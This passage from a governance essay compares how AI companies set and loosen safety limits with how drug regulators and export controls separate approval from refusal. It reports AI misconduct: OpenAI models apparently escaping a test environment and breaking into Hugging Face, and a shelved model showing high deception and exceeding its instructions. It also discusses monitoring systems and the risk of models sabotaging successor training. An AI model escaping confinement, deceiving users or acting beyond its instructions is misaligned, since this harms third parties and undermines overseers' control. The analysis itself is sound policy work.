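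Eight days earlier, on May 14, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that accompanied Opus 4's safeguards. The standard was meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. After the change, it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic treated this as a minor clarification. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before having to meet it, and that outsiders did not know how many employees had such access.

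The timing looks bad, but it has two plausible explanations. The company may never have meant to promise protection against trusted engineers, which is extremely hard to provide, and may have noticed the vague wording only when it had to comply with the standard. Or the approaching launch may have made a narrower reading more attractive. Both could be true. People who must meet a standard by a certain date are more likely to notice an ambiguity that helps them than one that doesn't, even when they act in good faith.

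Anthropic thus became stricter where the technology was ready and more lenient where full compliance might have delayed the model. Simply counting the changes would hide this pattern, because the tightening and the loosening would cancel out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. In earlier versions, the company had committed not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI reports that the new version removed this language, which had implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The new version also changed protection against theft by foreign governments from a future requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry.

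The rewrite also changed which dangers would trigger a response. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons and the references to hacking. It dropped the lower of two thresholds for automated research, which a model would have crossed by doing the job of a junior Anthropic researcher. A model would cross the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic added a category for models that might sabotage the training of their successors, and it kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

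Anthropic mainly argues that the level of danger depends on every leading developer. It says that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also points out that governments had moved slowly and that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Some of the old requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

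Another reason is the conflict of interest that joint ownership creates. Under the old policy, if Anthropic's own staff found that a model had crossed a high threshold, the company could have been forced to adopt very expensive safeguards or even stop. GovAI explains that this gave the company an incentive not to make that finding, whatever the tests suggested.

A company can deal with this incentive in two ways. It can reduce the consequences of an honest finding, or it can ask somebody who won't face those consequences to make it. Anthropic mostly did the first. Its staff can now report that a model is very dangerous without automatically stopping its release, so they have less reason to play the danger down, but the finding also has less effect. The company's independent outside reviewers are a step towards the second, but the February version required them only in narrow circumstances.

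Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the GovAI analysis, at first disliked the change. They thought it made the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. After a closer look, they became more favourable. They thought the new Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals made Anthropic more open and helped to compensate for the changes. On balance, they also preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still wanted Anthropic to do more, such as setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring a board vote before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

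The policy's exceptions fit the argument for drift better than any other episode here, because with each version competitors' behaviour became a more ordinary reason for Anthropic to do less. The first version, in 2023, let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The third starts from a lower level of future safeguards and adds more if other companies do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

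Three versions in two and a half years are not many, however, and the company learned a lot in that time about which safeguards it could build. The policy's wording has also been a poor guide to what Anthropic does. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have paused even under the old promise. Amodei paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, when no such promise was in force.

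### Risk reviews at Meta

The other cases involve a change in a limit, usually with little information about who controlled it, but Meta changed who had control. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's risk reviews. Previously, specialists had to approve changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before users received them. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually get an immediate automated decision with a list of requirements, and then confirm that it had met them. A person would review the project if it raised new risks or if the team wanted more advice.

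Meta told NPR that it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep using human experts for new and complex problems. The documents suggested that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that the company doesn't judge product managers and engineers mainly on how well they protect privacy. His point is close to the premise about pay in the argument for drift.

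The plan moves Meta towards joint ownership because the people who want to launch a feature also describe its risks. A team could get a favourable decision without lying, by answering the questionnaire optimistically. But the plan may also have reduced delays over trivial changes and given specialists more time for serious ones. The report gives no measure of harm before and after the change, so it cannot show whether Meta's limits became looser. The reviews were for social media features, and a chatbot's refusals may go through a different process.

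### Astra and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI made its limits much stricter in the summer of 2026, after some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

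On August 7 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says such a model could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help. As Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was sure, pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it.

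Eleven days later the company disclosed that it had also stopped one form of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that inspects signals inside the model as it writes each word or part of a word. If the system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required for the work it covers.

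The public version of Astra had stricter limits too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and that the company acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The broad release came 27 days after the first public warning.

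That is fast for a product the company considered capable of unprecedented harm. OpenAI's excellent engineers may have fixed the problems quickly, or the launch date may have limited how long anyone could look for them. Outsiders would need the test results to know which.

The decisions came from a group with an interest in the models. Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the new requirements publicly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Research leaders presumably want the largest training run to go ahead more than almost anyone, but the company put it on hold. This appears to be a counterexample to the argument for drift.

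But that argument assumes that serious harm is rare and comes late. Here the harm came early, the victim was a well-known company, and everyone knew whose models were responsible. The owner, who ordinarily feels little of the harm, felt a great deal of it that month. The case suggests that executives tighten limits after an incident they can see, but with biological misuse they may not see one until it is too late.

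Political pressure could also have contributed. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Another possible cause is a shortage of computing power. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra had strained its capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This is a weaker explanation for the August pause, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra then. A company that mainly wanted to save computing power would also be unlikely to spend an extra 20% on monitoring. The shortage may better explain why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was discussing a joint slowdown with rivals in September.

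### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

While OpenAI was tightening its controls, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. Constantin (2026) covered the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, then added OpenAI's denial. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

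According to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams had taken charge of separate dangers. Constantin argued that no single team could then see all the dangers together, although a head of safety above all of them might. For joint ownership, it matters more what else those senior staff do, which neither account settles. A biologist who works alongside product engineers but gets assignments and pay reviews from Jain could be fairly independent. One who also had to help a product launch on time would have the conflict described at the start, whatever the company called the team.

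### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. It had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. A safety executive announced the decision, but OpenAI hasn't said whether product leaders opposed it or who made the final decision.

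OpenAI deserves some credit for the cancellation, which was a real sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about refusal thresholds, because an assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so customers and safety staff could want the same thing. Joint ownership matters most when they disagree. The decision also left a gap of only weeks in OpenAI's plans, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November.

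Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but were uneasy about how the company had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd to debate whether to release it. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

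David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic within a week of the cancellation. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). He wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

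Robinson saw the work from inside, which gives his account some weight, though people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of staff. His complaint, which is mostly about speed, fits the theory of sincere bias, but he would probably make the same complaint about a company with fully separate teams and the same launch schedule.

OpenAI itself was moving towards some of what he wanted. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major run of the kind of training OpenAI had paused in August. The paper acknowledges that such documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

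### Hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, restricted its model at a different stage, by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It said it did this to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that the removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot later let anyone download the model. A company can't run a filter on somebody else's computer, and users can often retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, so removing knowledge is one of the few protections likely to last.

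Moonshot gave up some usefulness too, because defenders need many of the same skills. It has not explained who made the choice or whether anyone in charge of the product objected. The company might have worried about misuse, or about how governments would react to a freely available model that scored above 90%.

The previous model had scored 33%. Moonshot therefore made its new model less dangerous than it could have been, but still released one far better at hacking than its predecessor. Whether this counts as a stricter limit depends on whether the new model is compared with its predecessor or with what Moonshot could have released. The same problem affects every company whose models are improving, because an unchanged refusal rule will let through more dangerous help each year.

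### Inferring causes from public cases

Companies and journalists choose which changes the public hears about, and their choices can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose a company loosens its filters 70 times in a year and tightens them 30 times. If it announces half of the tightenings, because they make it look responsible, and a tenth of the loosenings, the public will hear about 15 tightenings and 7 loosenings, and the company will seem to be getting stricter. Selective reporting can also exaggerate loosening. Anthropic publicised its looser biology filter because customers had been asking for it, and reporters are more likely to write about a broken promise than a kept one.

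Even a complete list of changes would leave their causes uncertain. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI dispersed its main risk team in July 2026 and within weeks was pausing training and strengthening its safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in is a far more likely explanation for this added caution than the team's breakup, though a simple before-and-after comparison could suggest that the breakup caused it.

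The cases show that launches, rivals and incidents all affect safety limits, but they don't show how much it matters which team owns those limits. Meta changed who controlled its reviews, but nobody has published what happened to the risks. The other companies changed their limits while, as far as outsiders can tell, the same executives stayed in charge. Better evidence would come from a company that changed who controlled a threshold while its models, customers and recent incidents stayed much the same.

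Knowing about internal disagreements would help, because it could show whether safety staff asked for stricter limits and were overruled. Outsiders know about the doubts over GPT-4o mainly because the launch went wrong in public. If a tester objects to a biology filter, is overruled, and no attack follows, the company has no obvious reason to mention the objection. If it doesn't, outsiders can't tell whether the tester was mistaken or the company was lucky.

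A log of threshold changes would make these questions much easier to answer. Each entry could give the old and new thresholds, who requested the change, who approved it, any objections, and the rates of missed attacks and wrong refusals before and after. The company could delay publication or withhold details that would help an attacker. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but no AI company appears to have published a full log.

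## Independent power to reject: drug manufacture, trials and approval

Drug makers and their regulators have had decades to divide up decisions that most AI companies still leave to one or two executives. Their disputes are also better documented. When scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed about dangerous drugs, government investigators interviewed both sides and published accounts of who wanted a stricter limit, who refused, and what happened to each drug.

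### Rejecting a batch

American regulations require drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels and finished products (eCFR, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*). The unit must also approve or reject the specifications for a drug's strength and purity. Suppose a batch of tablets contains slightly too much of an impurity and the order is already late. The production manager can't ship the batch or raise the permitted amount of the impurity without the unit's approval. If the manager could change the limit alone, the unit's power to reject the batch would be easy to get around.

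Unlike the American rule, European rules explicitly require the unit to be independent of production. The European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice* (2013) require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and let the head of quality control approve or reject products "as he sees fit". They also require a Qualified Person, who must certify in a register that each batch meets the law and the terms of the drug's approval before anyone releases it. This person can delegate the job only to another Qualified Person. The register gives the Qualified Person a strong personal reason to resist pressure, since anyone investigating a bad batch can see who certified it.

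Even so, senior managers appoint the heads of both production and quality and decide how much money and equipment they get. The two heads also share some work, such as training staff and approving suppliers. This is sensible because machine operators are often the first to know that something is wrong, and the quality department finds problems sooner by talking to them.

Some manufacturers ignore this division. At one, according to FDAnews, inspectors found that someone outside the quality unit had both reviewed the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released it. The company's written procedures did not mention the quality unit's authority to reject a batch. The records at least allowed inspectors to discover that one person had done both jobs.

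Quality control is fairly easy to separate from production because two chemists who test the same cream should get nearly the same answer. Deciding how much of an impurity patients can tolerate is harder, and the company and its regulator mostly settle that before the factory makes its first commercial batch. An AI company that created a quality unit would still have to decide who writes the specification.

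### Results that the sponsor cannot see

The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually the company that developed the drug, has spent years and a great deal of money on it and wants the trial to succeed. This gives the sponsor a conflict of interest in judging the results as they come in. For many large trials, the sponsor sets up a data monitoring committee of outside experts, who examine these early results and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

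FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of 2006 guidance, describes how the arrangement should work. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* notes that the draft is not yet in effect. The committee discusses how patients on the new drug are doing compared with the others in a closed session, which only its members and the statistician who prepared the figures attend. The sponsor can attend a separate open session about matters such as recruitment and missing data, but shouldn't see the comparison.

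Comparing the two groups is often the only way to notice a danger. In a trial of 10,000 elderly patients, half of them on a new drug, 40 people having heart attacks might be ordinary for that age, and no doctor could tell from a single case whether the drug was responsible. If 30 of the 40 were taking the drug, the committee should be alarmed. The sponsor knows only the total, so it would have no reason for alarm and no difference between the groups to explain away.

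Keeping early results from a trial's sponsor deals with sincere bias more directly than a veto does. Unlike the agents in the company-sale experiment, the sponsor can't slant its reading of evidence it hasn't seen. It also can't react to bad early figures by quietly changing which outcome the trial measures. The FDA notes that the sponsor also benefits, because it can change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting that it was responding to the results.

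The committee weighs benefit against harm, and the FDA wants it to see evidence of both, because a side effect that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be tolerable in a cancer drug. One body can therefore make the whole trade-off, as defenders of joint ownership argue, but the committee's members have no part in running the trial and should have no significant financial connection with the sponsor except payment for serving. The FDA warns against making this financial rule too strict, since the researchers who know most about a disease have usually worked with companies in the field.

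The committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides whether to stop the trial. American regulations require a committee only for some emergency research on patients who can't give consent. But a sponsor must investigate whether a safety recommendation reveals a danger that it has to report, and the FDA can ask for the committee's records when the trial ends. A company that ignored a warning would then have to ask the same agency to approve the drug. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also only makes recommendations, but OpenAI doesn't then need an American regulator to approve the model.

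### Approval, fees and deadlines

The FDA can reject a drug whatever its maker wants, but it relies on the maker for most of the evidence. The company designs and pays for the trials, and the agency's staff analyse the results. *Drug Safety* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, explains that the FDA did not run its own trials because they cost too much. A single long-term safety trial might have cost $3 million to $7 million, while the agency had about $1.1 million a year for outside research on drugs already in use. The FDA often had to persuade companies to do further studies themselves, and by one estimate GAO cites, companies completed only 24% of such studies between 1991 and 2003.

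Companies also pay part of the regulator's costs. Since 1992 their fees have let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has aimed to decide on applications within a fixed time. In 2005 the fees covered $57.2 million of the $110.6 million spent by the FDA's Office of New Drugs. A company owes its application fee whether or not the drug is approved, so the agency doesn't lose that money by rejecting it. The deadline may be a stronger influence, because a reviewer with unanswered questions has to finish the review on time, ask for more evidence or miss the deadline.

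Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, looked for signs of this in the timing of approvals. After review deadlines were introduced, decisions clustered in the weeks just before each deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

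These estimates were imprecise because regulators withdraw few drugs. The likely range for the first figure ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis didn't support the conclusion. The researchers published corrected results and said the pattern remained. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues analyzed more data and again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Rushed reviews are a plausible cause, but difficult drugs may also take longer to review and could be riskier however much time reviewers had.

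If the finding is right, independence from the applicant isn't enough. The reviewers gained nothing from a drug's sales, but they still had a deadline, similar to a product's launch date.

### The office that had already said yes

Joint ownership can exist inside a regulator too. In the early 2000s the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided what to do if they turned out to be dangerous, so withdrawing a drug might mean accepting that its own approval had been a mistake. A separate Office of Drug Safety studied reports of harm, but GAO found that it served mainly as a consultant and had no independent power to act.

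The arrangement became a scandal over Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. A trial run by its maker, Merck, showed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller, but patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks. This could have been because naproxen protects the heart rather than because Vioxx harms it. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, and Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 after another trial confirmed the danger. Two months later David Graham, a scientist in the Office of Drug Safety, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had probably caused serious heart problems in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans. He argued that the staff who approve a drug become the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers.

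Vioxx is a weaker example of this than its reputation suggests. According to GAO, the safety office itself reviewed reports of heart problems in 2001 and concluded that the reports couldn't establish whether Vioxx was the cause, because the elderly patients who take arthritis drugs often have heart attacks anyway. An independent safety office relying on those reports might also have left Vioxx on sale. Merck's trial provided much better evidence, and the long delay before it led to a warning needs explaining.

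GAO looked closely at four other drugs and also described a dispute over antidepressants. Three of the disagreements had quite different endings.

| Drug | What safety staff wanted | What the approving office did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bextra, a painkiller | A boxed warning about severe skin reactions, March 2004 | Disagreed, then agreed about five months later | Its maker withdrew it in 2005 at the FDA's request |
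| Arava, for arthritis | Withdrawal because of liver failure, 2002 | Disagreed | It stayed on sale with stronger warnings |
| Antidepressants for children | Interim advice against all but one, 2004 | Asked outside experts to recheck the cases | The FDA ordered boxed warnings later that year |

The Bextra case fits Graham's complaint best. The safety staff estimated that severe skin reactions were 8 to 13 times as common with Bextra as with similar drugs, and two of their division directors agreed. The approving office still wanted another comparison before it accepted the warning. Five months is a long time for patients to take a drug without the warning, though the office could reasonably have wanted to check such a high figure.

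The approving office may well have been right about Arava. A panel of senior staff, including managers from the safety office, examined 16 cases of liver failure and judged Arava the likely cause of only two. Outside liver specialists found no definite cases. Even the director of the safety office disagreed with the staff who wanted to withdraw the drug. The FDA's outside advisers then met and voted unanimously that its benefits outweighed its risks. But the approving office hadn't let the safety staff present their analysis at the meeting, so the advisers reached a reasonable conclusion without hearing the main argument against it.

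The office also kept an epidemiologist from presenting his analysis linking antidepressants to suicidal thoughts in children, because it considered the analysis too preliminary. The directors of the Office of New Drugs and of the centre above it later told GAO that this had been a mistake. Control over a meeting's agenda can therefore matter as much as a vote, because whoever sets the agenda decides which evidence everyone else can weigh.

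The approving office was also larger, with 715 staff to the safety office's 106. It requested 71% of the analyses that the main safety division completed in 2004, while the division initiated only 7% itself. Some safety staff said their reports fell into a "black hole". The safety office couldn't give GAO a summary of the actions its staff had recommended that year because nobody had tracked them. It had also had eight directors in ten years, which probably weakened its position in disputes that outlasted a director.

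GAO didn't judge whether the science behind any decision was right, and it warned that its cases might not be typical. Staff in both offices said they usually agreed. The FDA objected to the word "consultant" and insisted that the offices were equal partners, but it could not identify a safety decision that the smaller office had the power to make.

### Reforms after Vioxx

In 2005 the FDA created a Drug Safety Oversight Board as its first remedy. Members who had worked on a drug's approval or safety review couldn't vote on that drug. This removed the most obvious conflict, but the board only advised the director of the FDA's drug centre, who was in charge of both offices. A separate procedure for staff who disagreed with a decision also depended on the director, who helped decide whether to open a case, chose the panel's chair and made the final ruling. By February 2006 nobody had used the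 board or the procedure to settle a formal dispute.

In September 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, published *The Future of Drug Safety*. It recommended putting a member of the safety office on the review team for each new drug and giving the two offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. It did not recommend moving drug safety to a separate agency. A good argument for this choice is that an office that studied only injuries would know less about the disease, the drug's benefits and the alternatives, all of which affect whether a risk is acceptable. The director of the Office of New Drugs had also made this argument to GAO.

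GAO's *Drug Safety* (2007) repeated the same findings in testimony the following year, and Congress then passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The act let the FDA require companies to study a danger after approval, order label changes, and restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a risky drug. Before this, the agency had often had to negotiate such measures with companies. In 2009 the two offices signed an agreement to share responsibility for significant safety issues, under a principle the FDA calls "equal voice".

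The reforms did more to increase the FDA's power over companies than to separate its offices. That may have been more useful, because both offices lacked good evidence in the Vioxx case, and an independent safety office with no power to demand a trial would still have lacked it.

### Aducanumab

The FDA's review of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, tested whether staff with different views could restrain an office determined to approve it. The drug's maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When the company examined further data, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline slightly, while the other still showed no benefit. FDA staff then worked closely with Biogen to decide what the results meant and how to present them.

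In November 2020 the agency gave its outside advisers a briefing document that it had written jointly with the company. The document also included an FDA statistician's argument against the drug. The advisers sided with the statistician. Ten voted that the favourable trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain and none voted that it could.

The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, for a reason it had not asked the advisers to consider. It used accelerated approval, which allows the sale of a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three advisers resigned. Biogen initially charged about $56,000 a year for the drug.

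Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's acting commissioner, asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. Two committees of the House of Representatives also investigated and concluded in December 2022 that the approval process had been "rife with irregularities". They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, and criticised the agency for failing to document some of its contacts properly. The inspector general reported in January 2025 on 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including this one. Biogen had stopped selling the drug by then.

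Close contact with a company isn't wrong in itself. Reviewers who discuss a trial's design early can prevent a useless trial, and a disease with no good treatment is a fair reason for extra effort. The idea behind the approval also looks better now than in 2021, because later drugs that remove amyloid have modestly slowed the disease in more convincing trials. But staff who have spent a year helping a company make its case are poorly placed to judge it, for the same reason that an engineer who has spent a year building a model is poorly placed to judge the model.

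The FDA's internal separation didn't stop the approval, because senior officials could override the statistician and the advisers. But it put their objections on the public record before the decision, so Congress and the press knew about the override almost at once, unlike with GPT-4o.

### Priority vouchers and who signs

In June 2025 the FDA began a programme that gave its leaders more control over the approval process. Under Commissioner Marty Makary, the agency offered "national priority vouchers" for selected drugs and aimed to cut their review times from 10–12 months to one or two. A drug could qualify if, for example, it met a large medical need, or if its maker would produce it in the United States or make it more affordable.

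Early accounts described the FDA's voucher programme as a sharp break with ordinary practice. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, an Associated Press report published by PBS, explained that drug office directors traditionally approve a drug in consultation with its reviewers. Under the voucher programme, according to people familiar with it, a committee of senior leaders voted on approval and staff reviewers had no vote. Vinay Prasad, then the agency's chief medical officer, led the committee.

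The Star Tribune's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track drug program* reports that George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's drug director, declined to sign off on approvals under the programme. After he resigned in November 2025 over an unrelated matter, the job of signing off was due to go to Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, who looked into the legal issues and also declined. It then went to Prasad's deputy. Like the Qualified Person's register, the need for a signature made officials think about their own responsibility, but it was a weak barrier because the agency could keep looking until somebody agreed.

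The FDA's written rules give the committee less power. Under FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026), which took effect in January, the council recommends which drugs should get vouchers and later advises the head of the relevant centre on whether those drugs are fit for approval. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* states that the approval decision remains with the centre. The agency aims to have the review team's office or division director sign, though according to FDA slides "the management chain may override" that person. Either the practice changed or senior leaders' votes had carried more weight than the rules gave them.

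Even under these rules, the same council helps choose a drug for special treatment and then comments on whether it is good enough. Its members have a stake in the programme's success, and a rejected drug would make their choice look poor. The consumer group CSPI (2026) points out that many of the senior leaders involved report directly to the commissioner, although the commissioner doesn't vote on approval. It also found that companies with White House deals on drug prices were marketing 10 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. Some overlap was likely because affordability was one of the programme's published aims, and the overlap doesn't show that anyone approved a bad drug in exchange for a lower price. But it gives a reviewer reason to wonder what would happen to a recommendation to refuse.

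Former officials disliked both the speed and the politics of the voucher programme. In Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*, Woodcock described reviewers as "scrambling around", and Richard Pazdur, a former head of the drug centre, said that a "firewall has been transgressed". Peter Stein, who used to run the Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Tidmarsh objected that the programme would change the legal basis of drug approvals, The Spokesman-Review reported. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) adds that a company could sue if it was denied a voucher that a rival received, or if the agency moved reviewers from the company's application to the rival's.

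The programme did get drugs to patients sooner. By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, several at least eight months early, according to *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The approved drugs included the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness. It is too soon to know whether the faster reviews missed any dangers. Vioxx was on the market for more than five years before its dangers led to its withdrawal.

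Reuters reported that month that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. McGovern notes that the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and that the council didn't vet the two most recent approvals. Career scientists again control the timetable for the drugs still under review. The council's influence apparently depended heavily on who was commissioner, so if leaders suspend a division of duties, it may return when they leave.

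### The patients a refusal harms

A regulator that the public blames only for harmful drugs has the same incentives as a safety team that never hears from the biologists it turns away. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and lawyers and senators take up their cases. But if the regulator delays a good drug, people die of their disease, and most of their families never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval.

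Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the harm that stricter drug approval does to patients. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. He found little evidence that the drugs kept off the market were mainly ineffective ones, and calculated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines.

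Part of that fall had other causes. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which hadn't passed the same law, though the decline there was smaller. Peltzman judged usefulness largely from what doctors bought, and doctors can be wrong for years about whether a drug works. His paper is better evidence that strict approval keeps some good drugs from patients than that it does more harm than good overall.

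The right degree of strictness should also vary with the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated it by weighing the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one, much as the neutral rule for refusals does. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. They calculated that the best figure was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had few good treatments, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which people often survive for many years.

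If companies tested 1,000 useless drugs for pancreatic cancer, about 25 would pass under the usual standard and about 250 under the looser one that the calculation supports. The extra approvals can be justified because a dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails but may lose years if the regulator rejects one that works. The calculation depends on how the researchers valued side effects and how many of the drugs they expected to work. It also leaves out some costs of a loose standard, such as the money that patients and insurers would spend on the extra useless drugs. Its most persuasive result is that a single standard can be too strict for one disease and too loose for another.

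The fees and deadlines of 1992 were partly a response to complaints about slow reviews, so the pressure that may have rushed some reviews also corrected an earlier bias toward delay. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the new system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had cost no more than about 56,000 years of life, even on the extreme assumption that the faster system caused all of that loss.

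## Promoting and refusing sales in one agency: export control

The US Commerce Department has to help American companies sell abroad, and it also refuses some of those sales, whereas the FDA has no duty to help drug companies sell their products. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods, such as chips and machine tools, while the State Department licenses weapons. Commerce therefore has joint ownership of promotion and refusal, but three other departments can object to its decisions. Officials, lawmakers and exporters have argued for years about how much those objections count.

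### Four departments and one application

Suppose an American company wants to sell a precision machine tool to a Chinese maker of car parts. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on how the bureau classifies the tool and who is buying it. If it needs one, the company applies to the bureau, whose staff have nine days to check the application and either decide the case or send it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The executive order that created this procedure, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), gave all three departments the right to review any application.

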